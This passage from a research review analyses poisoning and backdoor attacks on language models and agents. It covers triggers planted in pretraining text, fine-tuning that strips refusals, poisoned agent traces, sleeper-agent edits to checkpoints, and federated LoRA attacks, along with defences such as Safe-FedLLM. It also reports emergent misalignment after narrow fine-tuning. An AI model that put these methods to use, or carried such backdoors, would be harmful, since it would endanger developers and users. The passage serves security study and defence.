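2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it on pairs of answers to favour the safer one.
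3. Reinforcement learning, with a method called GRPO, had it attempt terminal tasks and rewarded it for correct solutions.

They tested two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without the attacker doing anything more.

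They also wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command. Others used ordinary technical prose to state, as a fact, that the trigger and the command were connected. The technical prose worked far better than the imitated conversations, whose final success rate was at most 3.2 per cent for any size and trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a learned way of responding but does not correct a false claim the model has learned.

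The table gives the results for the prose documents as percentages averaged over three training runs. In the first four result columns, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 sampled answers contained the harmful command. The last column gives the share of individual answers that contained it.

| Trigger | Weights | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, single answer |
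|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |

The backdoor was mostly dormant after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The backdoor became active when supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format. The next two stages changed little.

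The best-known result, 92.7 per cent, gives the attacker 32 tries at each prompt. The figure comparable with the attack success rates in earlier experiments is 50.9 per cent. Hu and colleagues defend the more generous count on the ground that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But repeated tries help less than one might expect. If every answer had the same independent chance p of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

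1 − (1 − p)³²

For the rare trigger in the largest model, p is 0.018 and the formula gives 44 per cent, but the measured figure is 10.5 per cent. The successes must therefore cluster on certain prompts or in certain training runs, and most prompts with the rare trigger never produced the command.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On requests without a trigger, the finished agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06 per cent of answers, and models trained without poison never did. The ordinary trigger worked just as well with file paths that did not occur in the poisoned documents.

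Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, and they expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different attack. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one brand over another. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, this raised preference for the favoured brand by about 19 points in both the smallest and largest models. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The trends may differ because clean fine-tuning uses ordinary questions and answers, which resemble those that reveal a brand preference but may never include a backdoor's trigger. Until someone repeats the agent experiment on much larger models, the trend is a weak basis for predictions.

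The results at lower poison rates are much less clear. Hu and colleagues retrained the largest model with less poison, using the rare trigger and one run per rate. They again counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 answers succeeded. The success rate fell from 20.0 per cent in the comparable run at a 0.1 per cent poison rate to 0.8 per cent at a 0.01 per cent poison rate. With 0.0005 per cent poison, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4 per cent (14 prompts in 1,000), a slight rise that Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. Only 0.07 per cent of individual answers succeeded at that rate. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so the effect is probably real, but it is very small.

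In further runs, 250 documents produced no successes at any size, so 250 is not a general threshold. This is consistent with the findings of Souly and colleagues, because a harmful command in the right context is harder to teach than gibberish and the documents were much shorter. A poison rate of 0.0005 per cent in 100 billion tokens is 500,000 tokens, so the 2,500 documents averaged about 200 tokens each, and 250 of them held only about an eighth as much text as the 250 in the earlier study. At the main rate of 0.1 per cent, the attacker needed roughly 500,000 documents.

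It is unknown whether this attack also needs a constant number of poisoned documents. With 50,000 of them, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for the larger model and corpus. But 20.8 per cent is more than any of the three models of that size reached at the full poison rate, so single runs vary too much to settle the question.

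### Whether the poison reaches the corpus

All of these pretraining experiments put the poison directly into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would reach the training data if an attacker posted it in website comment sections. They took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments in saved copies with poisoned ones, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3.

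Only 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the poisoned comments, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 per cent of all pages. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. For the 500,000 documents in the main agent experiment, the figures are nearly 400 million pages and about 13 million comments.

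These estimates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they did not measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would stop. Their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far less text than a document in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them might not be enough. However, an attacker who owns a website is not limited to comments and can fill whole pages. Advertisements proved useless because the crawler saves a page before they load.

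*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that opponents of AI have built to waste crawlers' time with endless generated pages or to feed them text and code with deliberate errors. The study found 564 distinct documents from three sites serving such material in Common Crawl, and one page in FineWeb. Deliberately bad data has therefore entered a public training corpus, but there is no sign that it has affected a model. The tools are meant to cause general damage, which depends on the share of bad data, and a few hundred pages are a negligible share of any large corpus.

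### What filtering can remove

A central developer can inspect every training document, whereas a federated server cannot inspect its clients' data. The usual filters are poorly suited to finding poisoned data, however, because they check only its form. One tool that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2026 generates faulty code. About two thirds of its samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6 per cent passed a public filtering process for code, compared with 95.0 per cent of genuine code.

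Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, which also helps against some poison. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and other unnatural strings but preserved about two thirds of false claims written in normal prose. The most effective poison in the agent experiments was written in normal prose too.

Filters designed to find poison can do better. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for collections of images and captions. Because poisoned examples must act together to influence a model, the filter looks for suspicious patterns that many examples share. It suppressed a variety of attacks in tests of 19 configurations, but it also removed harmless examples from clean collections, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

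Filters may miss poisoned text because it need not contain the behaviour it teaches. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training text. They used an optimisation method to craft other text that taught the same responses, and needed less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens. They wanted to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same principle.

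If an attack needs a constant number of documents, a filter has to be very good to stop it. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the poisoned documents forces the attacker to supply 25,000 instead of 250. Supplying that many is a real obstacle for someone who posts comments by hand but a minor one for someone who generates pages automatically. Against an attack that already needs 500,000 documents, the same filter would raise the number to 50 million.

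### An attacker who cannot adjust

Someone who publishes poisoned text also doesn't know whether a crawler will copy it, when it will appear in training, or what post-training will follow. Unlike a malicious client, they cannot adapt during training.

The agent experiments show that an attack can succeed without this knowledge. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the model's design nor the format of its conversations, and they scattered the poison at random through the corpus. But the outcome was hard to predict. In three runs of a model with 1.7 billion weights and the ordinary trigger, the final success rate ranged from 24 to 84 per cent, where one success in 32 answers was enough to count. An attacker who relies on publishing text can't find out how well the backdoor works until the developer releases the model.

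Such an attacker can still test a text before posting it. Developers of open models publish their data sources and filtering tools, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker would run the text through those tools first. If the text fails to affect one model but stays online, it may also enter the training data for the next.

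## Fine-tuning attacks in both settings

An attacker who poisons pretraining data has to outweigh trillions of tokens of other text, and later training may undo the effect. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, often a few thousand examples, and little or no training follows. The attacker may also be able to supply the examples directly, as a customer of a central provider or as a client in federated learning.

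### Why a little training can change a large model

Pretraining teaches a model how to answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Safety training then makes refusal the more likely response to harmful requests, but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Further training can undo safety training just by making a harmful answer more likely than a refusal.

A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a reply can begin only with a refusal or with compliance, and the refusal scores 3.9 higher. The probability of refusing is then 1 / (1 + e^(−3.9)), or 98 per cent. If fine-tuning lowers the difference by 6, to −2.1, the probability falls to 11 per cent.

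Very small changes to the weights can add up to such a shift. If the score is a sum over 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, moving every weight by 0.0015 in the right direction changes the score by about 6. Gradient descent finds that direction easily when all the fine-tuning examples show the model complying, because their gradients point in largely the same direction.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this kind of training cheap. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, write the correction to a weight matrix W₀ as the product of two smaller matrices:

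W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number such as 8 or 16. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Many implementations also multiply the product AB by a fixed constant.

Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would adjust 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to adapt a model with 8 billion weights by training 3.41 million, about 0.04 per cent of the total. The trained matrices form an adapter, a small file that a provider can store for each customer and a client can easily send to a server.

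### Customers who fine-tune a private copy

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy and runs it on its own machines. In a fine-tuning attack on such a service, the customer is the attacker and wants a capable model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on a few examples can make a model answer harmful requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, for less than 20 cents. The share of harmful answers on their test rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten examples raised it from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and a hundred raised it to 80 per cent. Another set of ten examples trained the model to obey but contained nothing harmful,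 so a filter for harmful content would have let them through. These worked nearly as well on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Customers who fine-tune a model on harmless tasks can also weaken its safety behaviour by accident. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists this as a known side effect.

Ten examples were enough when they made up the whole fine-tuning set. Souly and colleagues, whose pretraining experiments found that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents, also tested mixing harmful examples with ordinary ones in fine-tuning. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80 per cent, even when the number of clean examples varied by a factor of 100. In earlier work by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, a similar backdoor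 planted in pretraining did not survive post-training, an obstacle that an attacker with access to the fine-tuning data avoids.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also have broader effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model gave none. The fine-tuned model still usually refused direct requests for harmful help, so it had not simply lost its safety training. When the researchers paired the insecure code with a trigger during training, the resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

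The provider has every training example and controls the fine-tuned model, so it can screen the data, test the model and close the customer's account. Screening can miss an attack, however, because examples that look harmless individually can still cause damage.

### Poisoned datasets for agents

In other attacks the developer is the victim. A company that wants a better coding agent may download a fine-tuning set, buy one, or record an existing agent at work. These recordings, called traces, contain the agent's instructions, the commands it issued and the results.

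*Malice in Agentland* (2025) distinguishes three places where a backdoor can enter. An attacker may poison a dataset that the developer obtains from someone else, or tamper with a model before the developer fine-tunes it. The attacker may also corrupt the environment, such as a website, in which a "teacher" model produces traces. In that case the developer itself records the bad behaviour, so it has no outside supplier to suspect.

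According to *Silent Sabotage* (2025), altering 5 per cent of the collected traces is enough to make an agent leak confidential information, among other hidden behaviours. In a set of 10,000 traces, that would be 500, which is of the same order as the 750 poisoned examples that *SilentCall* needed to make a model misuse its tools. This poison rate is far higher than in the pretraining experiments, but a single compromised website may supply a few hundred traces.

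Coding agents are attractive targets because they can run commands on a programmer's computer. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues described in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. Such an attack could expose passwords and unreleased code on the programmer's machine. The researchers, who work on Microsoft's security research and AI red teams, treat post-training as a supply chain in which a developer depends on data and models from strangers.

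*Kerkoporta* (2026) tests such backdoors inside Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that let a model edit files and run commands. It trains versions of the open model Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion weights, first on the work of a much larger model in the same family, using about 15,000 coding tasks, and then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning needed only four graphics processors for each model, so a small group could carry out the attack.

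*Kerkoporta* also distinguishes between a model that attempts the malicious action and an attack that works from start to finish. A model may respond to the trigger with a malformed command that does nothing. Hu and colleagues' figure of 50.9 per cent for their pretraining backdoor measures attempts, because it counts answers that contain the harmful command.

### Tampered checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Developers often start from one that somebody else has published on a site such as Hugging Face. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint has as much control as the dishonest training company in *BadNets*. They can choose all the data, repeat the training until the backdoor works, and test the result before publishing it.

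An attacker can tamper with a checkpoint without adding malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file, which runs when someone opens the file, from a backdoor in the weights. A security program that looks for executable code won't find a backdoor in the weights, because it is stored as ordinary numbers, like the weights of any other model.

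Further training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. Microsoft cites earlier experiments by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to do so, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, reports that backdoors can persist when users adapt a model and can carry over to new tasks. As with backdoors planted in pretraining, the likely reason is that the user's examples don't contain the trigger.

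An attacker may not even need to train the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how to turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units inside a network that each compute one number. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, makes the agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appears, without any retraining. Because the attack uses no data, poison rate does not apply to it. But concentrating the change in a few neurons leaves unusual weights, which Microsoft found that leading AI agents could identify.

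Developers can protect themselves in part by checking where a checkpoint comes from. A digital signature can confirm that a file came from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since. As *Agents of Chaos* notes, such provenance records do not establish that the model behaves safely. The publisher may have fine-tuned it on a dataset without knowing the data was poisoned.

### Harmful clients in federated instruction tuning

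Federated instruction tuning does the same kind of further training on data that stay with the clients. Each client trains a LoRA adapter on its own instructions and answers, and the server combines the adapters. Companies might do this to build a shared assistant without showing one another their customers' conversations.

In 2024 Ye, Chai and colleagues demonstrated a simple attack on this arrangement. Malicious clients follow the training procedure but train on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which another language model can generate. This is data poisoning, so the clients do not need to falsify their updates. Honest clients also teach the model to follow instructions, and their conversations differ widely, so a malicious update does not stand out by its size or its distance from the rest. In the researchers' tests, the attack lowered the rate of safe answers by up to 70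 per cent, and existing defences recovered at most 4 percentage points.

Tao and colleagues used the same setup with newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They simulated ten clients with 500 examples each, and the server picked three clients at random in each of 100 rounds. Honest clients trained on real chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Malicious clients trained on either BeaverTails, a published dataset that includes harmful answers, or examples generated for the attack.

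The table shows the results for Llama3.1-8B when malicious clients used BeaverTails and the server used FedAvg. Each figure is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that MD-Judge, a language model trained to assess safety, classified as safe.

| Malicious clients out of 10 | Honest clients use LMSYS-Chat | Honest clients use WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8 | 53.9 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 10.6 |
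| 3 | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 5.0 |

Most of the damage came from the first two malicious clients. When two of the ten clients are malicious, the server picks only honest clients in 47 per cent of rounds, and those rounds were not enough to repair the model. The result was similar when the attackers used generated examples.

The size of the drop depends on how it is measured. On a cruder test, which looks for set patterns in the text, the rate of safe answers with two malicious clients and LMSYS-Chat was 60.8 per cent, down from 90.8. Both tests showed serious damage, but only the cruder one showed that most answers were still safe. A separate score for the general quality of answers barely changed, from 2.7 to 3.2 with LMSYS-Chat and from 4.2 to 3.8 with WildChat. Testing only for quality on the server would therefore have given no reason to suspect an attack.

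It is less clear that the attackers removed existing safety training. The comparison model, which honest clients fine-tuned, already gave unsafe answers to between a quarter and almost half of the harmful requests. In addition, "Llama3.1-8B" is Meta's name for the version with only pretraining, while the safety-trained version has "Instruct" in its name. If Tao and colleagues used the pretrained version, the honest conversations were teaching the model to refuse, and the attackers stopped it from learning to. That outcome is equally bad for a consortium, but the figures would not measure how well a model's original safety training withstands an attack.

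### Safe-FedLLM

Tao and colleagues propose Safe-FedLLM, a defence that evaluates each client by the direction in which its adapter changes. The server cannot read the clients' conversations, but training on harmful answers leaves a recognisable pattern in the adapter's B matrices.

Before federated training begins, the server trains a small classifier, or probe, on updates that it knows to be honest or malicious. For each new update, it takes the change in the B matrices of the model's first layer, strings the numbers together into a vector x, and scales x to length 1. It then computes

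s = σ(a · x + c)

where a and c are numbers that the probe has learned, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A high s means that the update is probably malicious.

The server converts these probabilities into a trust factor for each client, then multiplies the client's usual FedAvg weight by that factor. If three clients hold equal amounts of data and have factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the suspect client's share of the combined update falls from a third to about 5 per cent. If the average factor in a round is below 0.2, the server discards the whole round.

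The probe-based check has three versions. The step-level version applies the probe after every local training step, while the client-level version applies it to the client's final update and averages the results over rounds. Both become less precise as the shared model changes, so both fix each client's trust factor after 20 rounds. The shadow-level version avoids this problem by having each client train a second adapter, used only for the check, from a fixed starting point.

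With three malicious clients in ten, the percentages of safe answers on Llama3.1-8B were as follows. The attackers again used BeaverTails.

| Server rule | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 75.8 | 53.9 |
| FedAvg | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4 | 6.0 |
| FoolsGold | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step level | 76.4 | 52.5 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client level | 66.0 | 54.8 |
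| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 77.1 | 51.4 |

The older rules barely helped, and on WildChat they did slightly worse than FedAvg. Safe-FedLLM restored the model to about the level it reached without an attack. Its shadow-level version kept 75 per cent of answers safe with LMSYS-Chat even when half of the clients were malicious. On Qwen2.5-7B with three malicious clients, that version kept 96 to 97 per cent of answers safe, but the step-level and client-level versions fell below 60 per cent on one combination of datasets.

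The defence adds only about five minutes to a run of two hours and 35 minutes. But the shadow-level version raises memory use from 21 to 41 gigabytes, which may be too much for some clients.

These tests favour the defence because Tao and colleagues trained the probe on examples from the same datasets that the attackers used, though not on the same examples. A real server would not know what its attackers planned to teach the model. The probe also has to be retrained for each new model, and it works only if clients start their adapters from the same random numbers as the probe's training data.

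A more serious problem is that the malicious clients in the tests followed the training procedure. A Byzantine client could presumably train its real adapter on harmful conversations and its shadow adapter, which is the one the server checks, on harmless ones.

### Two matrices and one product

LoRA also creates a weakness that FedAvg on full models doesn't have. Many federated systems average the clients' A matrices and B matrices separately, then multiply the two averages. Servers that check for suspicious updates often check A and B separately as well. But only their product changes the model, and Dong and colleagues point out that two matrices that each look normal can have a harmful product.

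For example, each entry of AB is a sum of r terms, each of which multiplies a number from A by a number from B. Suppose r is 16 and all the numbers are either 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the terms partly cancel and the sum is typically about 0.04 in magnitude. If the signs match, every term is 0.01 and the sum is 0.16. The change to the model is then four times as large, but a check on the size of each matrix would not detect the difference, because the entries of A and B are the same size in both cases.

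Separate averaging adds a further complication. Let A₁ and B₁ be the averages for the honest clients, and A₂ and B₂ those for the malicious ones. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, the model changes by

(0.8A₁ + 0.2A₂)(0.8B₁ + 0.2B₂) = 0.64A₁B₁ + 0.16A₁B₂ + 0.16A₂B₁ + 0.04A₂B₂

The attackers' own product has a weight of only 4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the server averaged the products. The two mixed terms have a combined weight of 32 per cent. No client sent these mixed products, so the server could inspect every client's AB and still miss part of the effect.

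In Gradient Assembly Poisoning, the attack that Dong and colleagues built on this, the attacker first works out an adapter with the desired behaviour. Malicious clients then move the shared averages towards it over many rounds, while keeping each matrix within the range of honest ones. The malicious clients don't need other clients' data or contact with each other.

Dong and colleagues tested it on older models with ten clients, two of them malicious. All ten took part in every round. The table gives three of their measures without and with the attack. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer.

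| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Answers with malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0.0% → 0.7% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.3% → 5.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.4% → 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.4% → 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.1% → 5.1% |

The attack did damage, but its effect varied by model and metric. Perplexity rose sharply on four of the five models, while BLEU did not change on the largest model and improved on LLaMA-13B. In the paper's introduction, however, BLEU on LLaMA-13B falls from 0.83 to 0.71, which matches the headline figure of a 14.5 per cent reduction. Another headline figure, an increase of more than 800 per cent in factual errors, is based on one group of topics, where the error rate rose from 0.81 to 7.56 per cent. The measured results therefore support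 a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. Separate checks leave a gap that a few clients can exploit, but the great majority of answers in these tests contained no malicious content.

Nor is the gap unavoidable. Dong and colleagues accept that a server could examine the products, and say that designers avoid this to keep aggregation simple. The size of a product is in fact cheap to compute, because

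‖AB‖² = trace(AᵀA · BBᵀ)

where the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. AᵀA and BBᵀ have only r rows and r columns each, so the server never has to build the full matrix. Such a check would expose the matched signs in the example above, but not a modest change in a harmful direction.

Clients can also make much more specific changes. In *ShadeEdit* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that two malicious clients out of ten implanted chosen false or biased statements in a shared model with an average success rate of 99.5 per cent across eight aggregation rules.

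### What each attacker needs and who is harmed

| Point of attack | Access needed | Amount used in the tests | Who gets the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | A customer account | 10 harmful examples, with no others | That customer |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Influence over the data or the place where the developer records it | 50 to 90 examples for a backdoor that disables refusals; 5% of an agent's traces | The developer and its users |
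| Published checkpoint | An open model and somewhere to publish it | No data; fewer than ten edited neurons | Anyone who downloads the model or uses a product built on it |
| Federated clients with harmful data | Membership, or a hacked member | 2 clients of 10, with 20% of the examples | Every participant |
| Federated clients with false LoRA matrices | The same, plus control of the training software | 2 clients of 10 | Every participant |

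Two malicious clients in the tests by Tao and colleagues held 1,000 examples, a hundred times as many as the customer who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The amounts are hard to compare because the clients' training also included 4,000 examples from honest participants, which could offset the malicious ones, while the customer's examples had nothing to offset them. The tests also didn't include a share of malicious clients smaller than a fifth, so they don't show what one client in ten could do.

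The amount of data an attacker needs also depends on the goal. An attacker who wants the model to comply with every harmful request probably needs a sizeable share of the data, because honest conversations include refusals, which train the model to do the opposite. Honest data counteract a backdoor much less because they lack the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed in centralised fine-tuning is nearly constant. If that also holds in federated fine-tuning, a single client with a few hundred examples might be enough. It may not hold, because FedAvg would dilute that client's update.

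A customer who fine-tunes a private copy of a model usually wants the changed behaviour, and the people harmed are outsiders, such as the targets of a scam that the model helps to write. Other customers keep the original model. In federated learning, the attacker changes the model that everyone receives. A bank that contributed only honest data could then offer its customers an assistant that gives dangerous advice. The bank could not search the other members' data for harmful examples because those data are private, so it would depend on the server to identify the responsible member from its updates, as Safe-FedLLM tries to do.

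Poisoned public datasets and checkpoints can spread even further than an attack on a consortium, which has a limited number of members. Their reach depends on how many developers choose to use them, which an attacker can't control.

The damage is also easier to repair in the centralised setting, where a provider that catches a malicious customer can delete one adapter. A federated server has to repair or replace the shared model. Ye, Chai and colleagues proposed that the server fine-tune the model again on its own safe examples, which raised the rate of safe answers by up to 69 percentage points in their tests. The server does not need the clients' data for this, but it has to know which behaviour to correct, so it cannot target a backdoor whose trigger it does not know.

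## Whether control of updates adds power beyond control of data

A Byzantine client can do everything a data poisoner can, since it can train correctly on false examples and send the result. It can also send updates that no data would produce. The argument that federated learning is more exposed relies heavily on this extra freedom, which someone who supplies data to a centralised run does not have. In theory, the freedom adds no power in some systems and a good deal in others. Experiments on centralised training also show how closely an attacker can approximate a chosen gradient by supplying only data.

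### Turning a false gradient into false data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied personalised federated learning, in which each user gets a model of their own and a shared model ties these together. Training looks for the shared weights ρ and the users' weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on that minimise

Σₙ [Lₙ(θₙ) + λ‖ρ − θₙ‖²]

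Here Lₙ is the total loss of user n's model on that user's data. The second term penalises differences between the user's model and the shared model, with strength λ. Each user sends the server the gradient of their own penalty, which moves the shared model towards their personal one.

The attacker in this paper wants the shared model to reach particular weights, such as those of a model with a backdoor. The paper proves that if false gradients can achieve this, a false dataset can bring the model as close to those weights as the attacker likes. The proof requires the loss to be convex, which means bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck, and the false gradients to settle to a fixed value. It also requires that any user who supplies enough data ends up with a personal model close to the one their data reflect. Linear and logistic regression, two simple and widely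 used methods, meet this last condition.

The proof relies on the attacker's personal model. Suppose each model has a single weight, and nine honest users have so much data that their personal weights settle at values adding up to 9. The shared weight then settles at the mean of all ten personal weights. To bring it to −5, the attacker needs a personal weight of −59, the same number that a Byzantine client had to send to a server that takes a plain mean. Here the attacker can get close to that weight through their choice of data alone. If they label enough examples the way a model with a weight of −59 would, unmodified software fits a weight close to −59 and reports the matching gradient.

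The attacker may need little data. For linear regression, a single invented example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and its answer with the square of that number, so a simple check for outliers could catch it. If the examples were of ordinary size, the attacker would need a number of them that grows with the square of the number of users. In a test on MNIST, ten honest users held a total of 60,000 images, and the attacker needed 2,000 poisoned images to make the shared model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The poisoned images had pixel values outside the valid range, and a version of the attack restricted to valid images needed many more.

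Control of updates and control of data can be equally powerful even when neither gives an attacker much power. Farhadkhani and colleagues also tried a penalty that grows with the distance ‖ρ − θₙ‖ instead of its square. This limits each user's pull on the shared model to λ, however extreme their personal model is, and the gradient attack that had taken over the squared version failed. The theorem holds for both penalties. The limit on each user's influence protects the system equally well against false gradients and false data.

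Because of the equivalence, known limits on defences also apply to data poisoning. If F of N users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model will be closer to the mean of the honest users' preferred models than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between any two of those models. With two malicious users in ten, that limit is a quarter of the largest distance.

The theorem doesn't cover deep neural networks as a whole. Swapping two neurons in a network changes its weights but not its behaviour, so even unlimited data cannot determine a single set of weights. Farhadkhani and colleagues could apply their theory only to a network's last layer, with all earlier layers fixed. Their attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded in this setting. An attacker would also have to find inputs that produce the required values inside the network.

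### The same order of training error

The 2022 theorem doesn't cover servers that use a robust aggregation rule. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asking whether defending against Byzantine clients is excessive if the only realistic threat is bad data.

They measured training error, which is how far the honest clients' average loss on their own data lies above its lowest possible value. Under the best defence, the worst attack leaves an error of order

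(f/n) · (ζ²/μ) + (b/m) · (σ²/μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of clients, and f is the number that the attacker controls completely.
- m is the number of examples each client holds, and b is the number of corrupted examples at each of the other clients.
- ζ² measures data heterogeneity. It is an upper limit on the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient.
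- σ² measures variation within a client. It is an upper limit on the average squared distance between the gradient of one example and the mean over that client's uncorrupted examples.
- μ measures how steep the loss is away from its minimum. The squared length of the gradient is always at least 2μ times the remaining error.

"Of order" means that the formula leaves out constant factors, so it can compare situations but cannot predict an exact loss.

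The first term is the same whether the f clients poison their data or send arbitrary updates, because data poisoning alone can create an ambiguity that no server can resolve. Suppose ten clients each hold one number, up to two of them are attackers who may falsify their data, and the server wants the mean of the honest clients' numbers. Eight clients report 0 and two report 10. If the two are attackers, the right answer is 0. If they are honest clients with unusual data, and two of the other eight are attackers who copied the majority, the right answer is 20/8, or 2.5. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so its safest answer is 1.25, which is wrong by 1.25 either way.

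Poisoners can therefore always force an error of this order. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a server can keep the error from Byzantine clients to the same order by combining worker momentum with the trimmed mean. Since Byzantine clients are at least as powerful as poisoners, the worst error is of the same order for both.

The formula also shows whether it is worse to corrupt a few clients completely or all of them slightly. Suppose 100 clients hold 1,000 examples each, and the attacker can corrupt 10,000 examples, or 10 per cent of the total. If these make up the entire data of ten clients, then f/n is 0.1 and b is 0, which leaves an error of order 0.1ζ²/μ. If the attacker corrupts 100 examples at every client, f is 0 and b/m is 0.1, so the error is of order 0.1σ²/μ. With μ set to 1, the results for three combinations are:

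| Corrupted data | ζ² = 4, σ² = 1 | ζ² = 1, σ² = 4 | ζ² = 0, σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data of 10 clients | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10% of the data of every client | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that wholly corrupted clients are the greater danger in practice, because real clients' data often differ widely. By their formula, this is true only when clients differ from each other more than the examples within a client do. The variation within a client, σ², may be large if the client has many kinds of pictures, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every system with heterogeneous data. If all honest clients have the same data, wholly corrupted clients cause no lasting error, although training takes longer.

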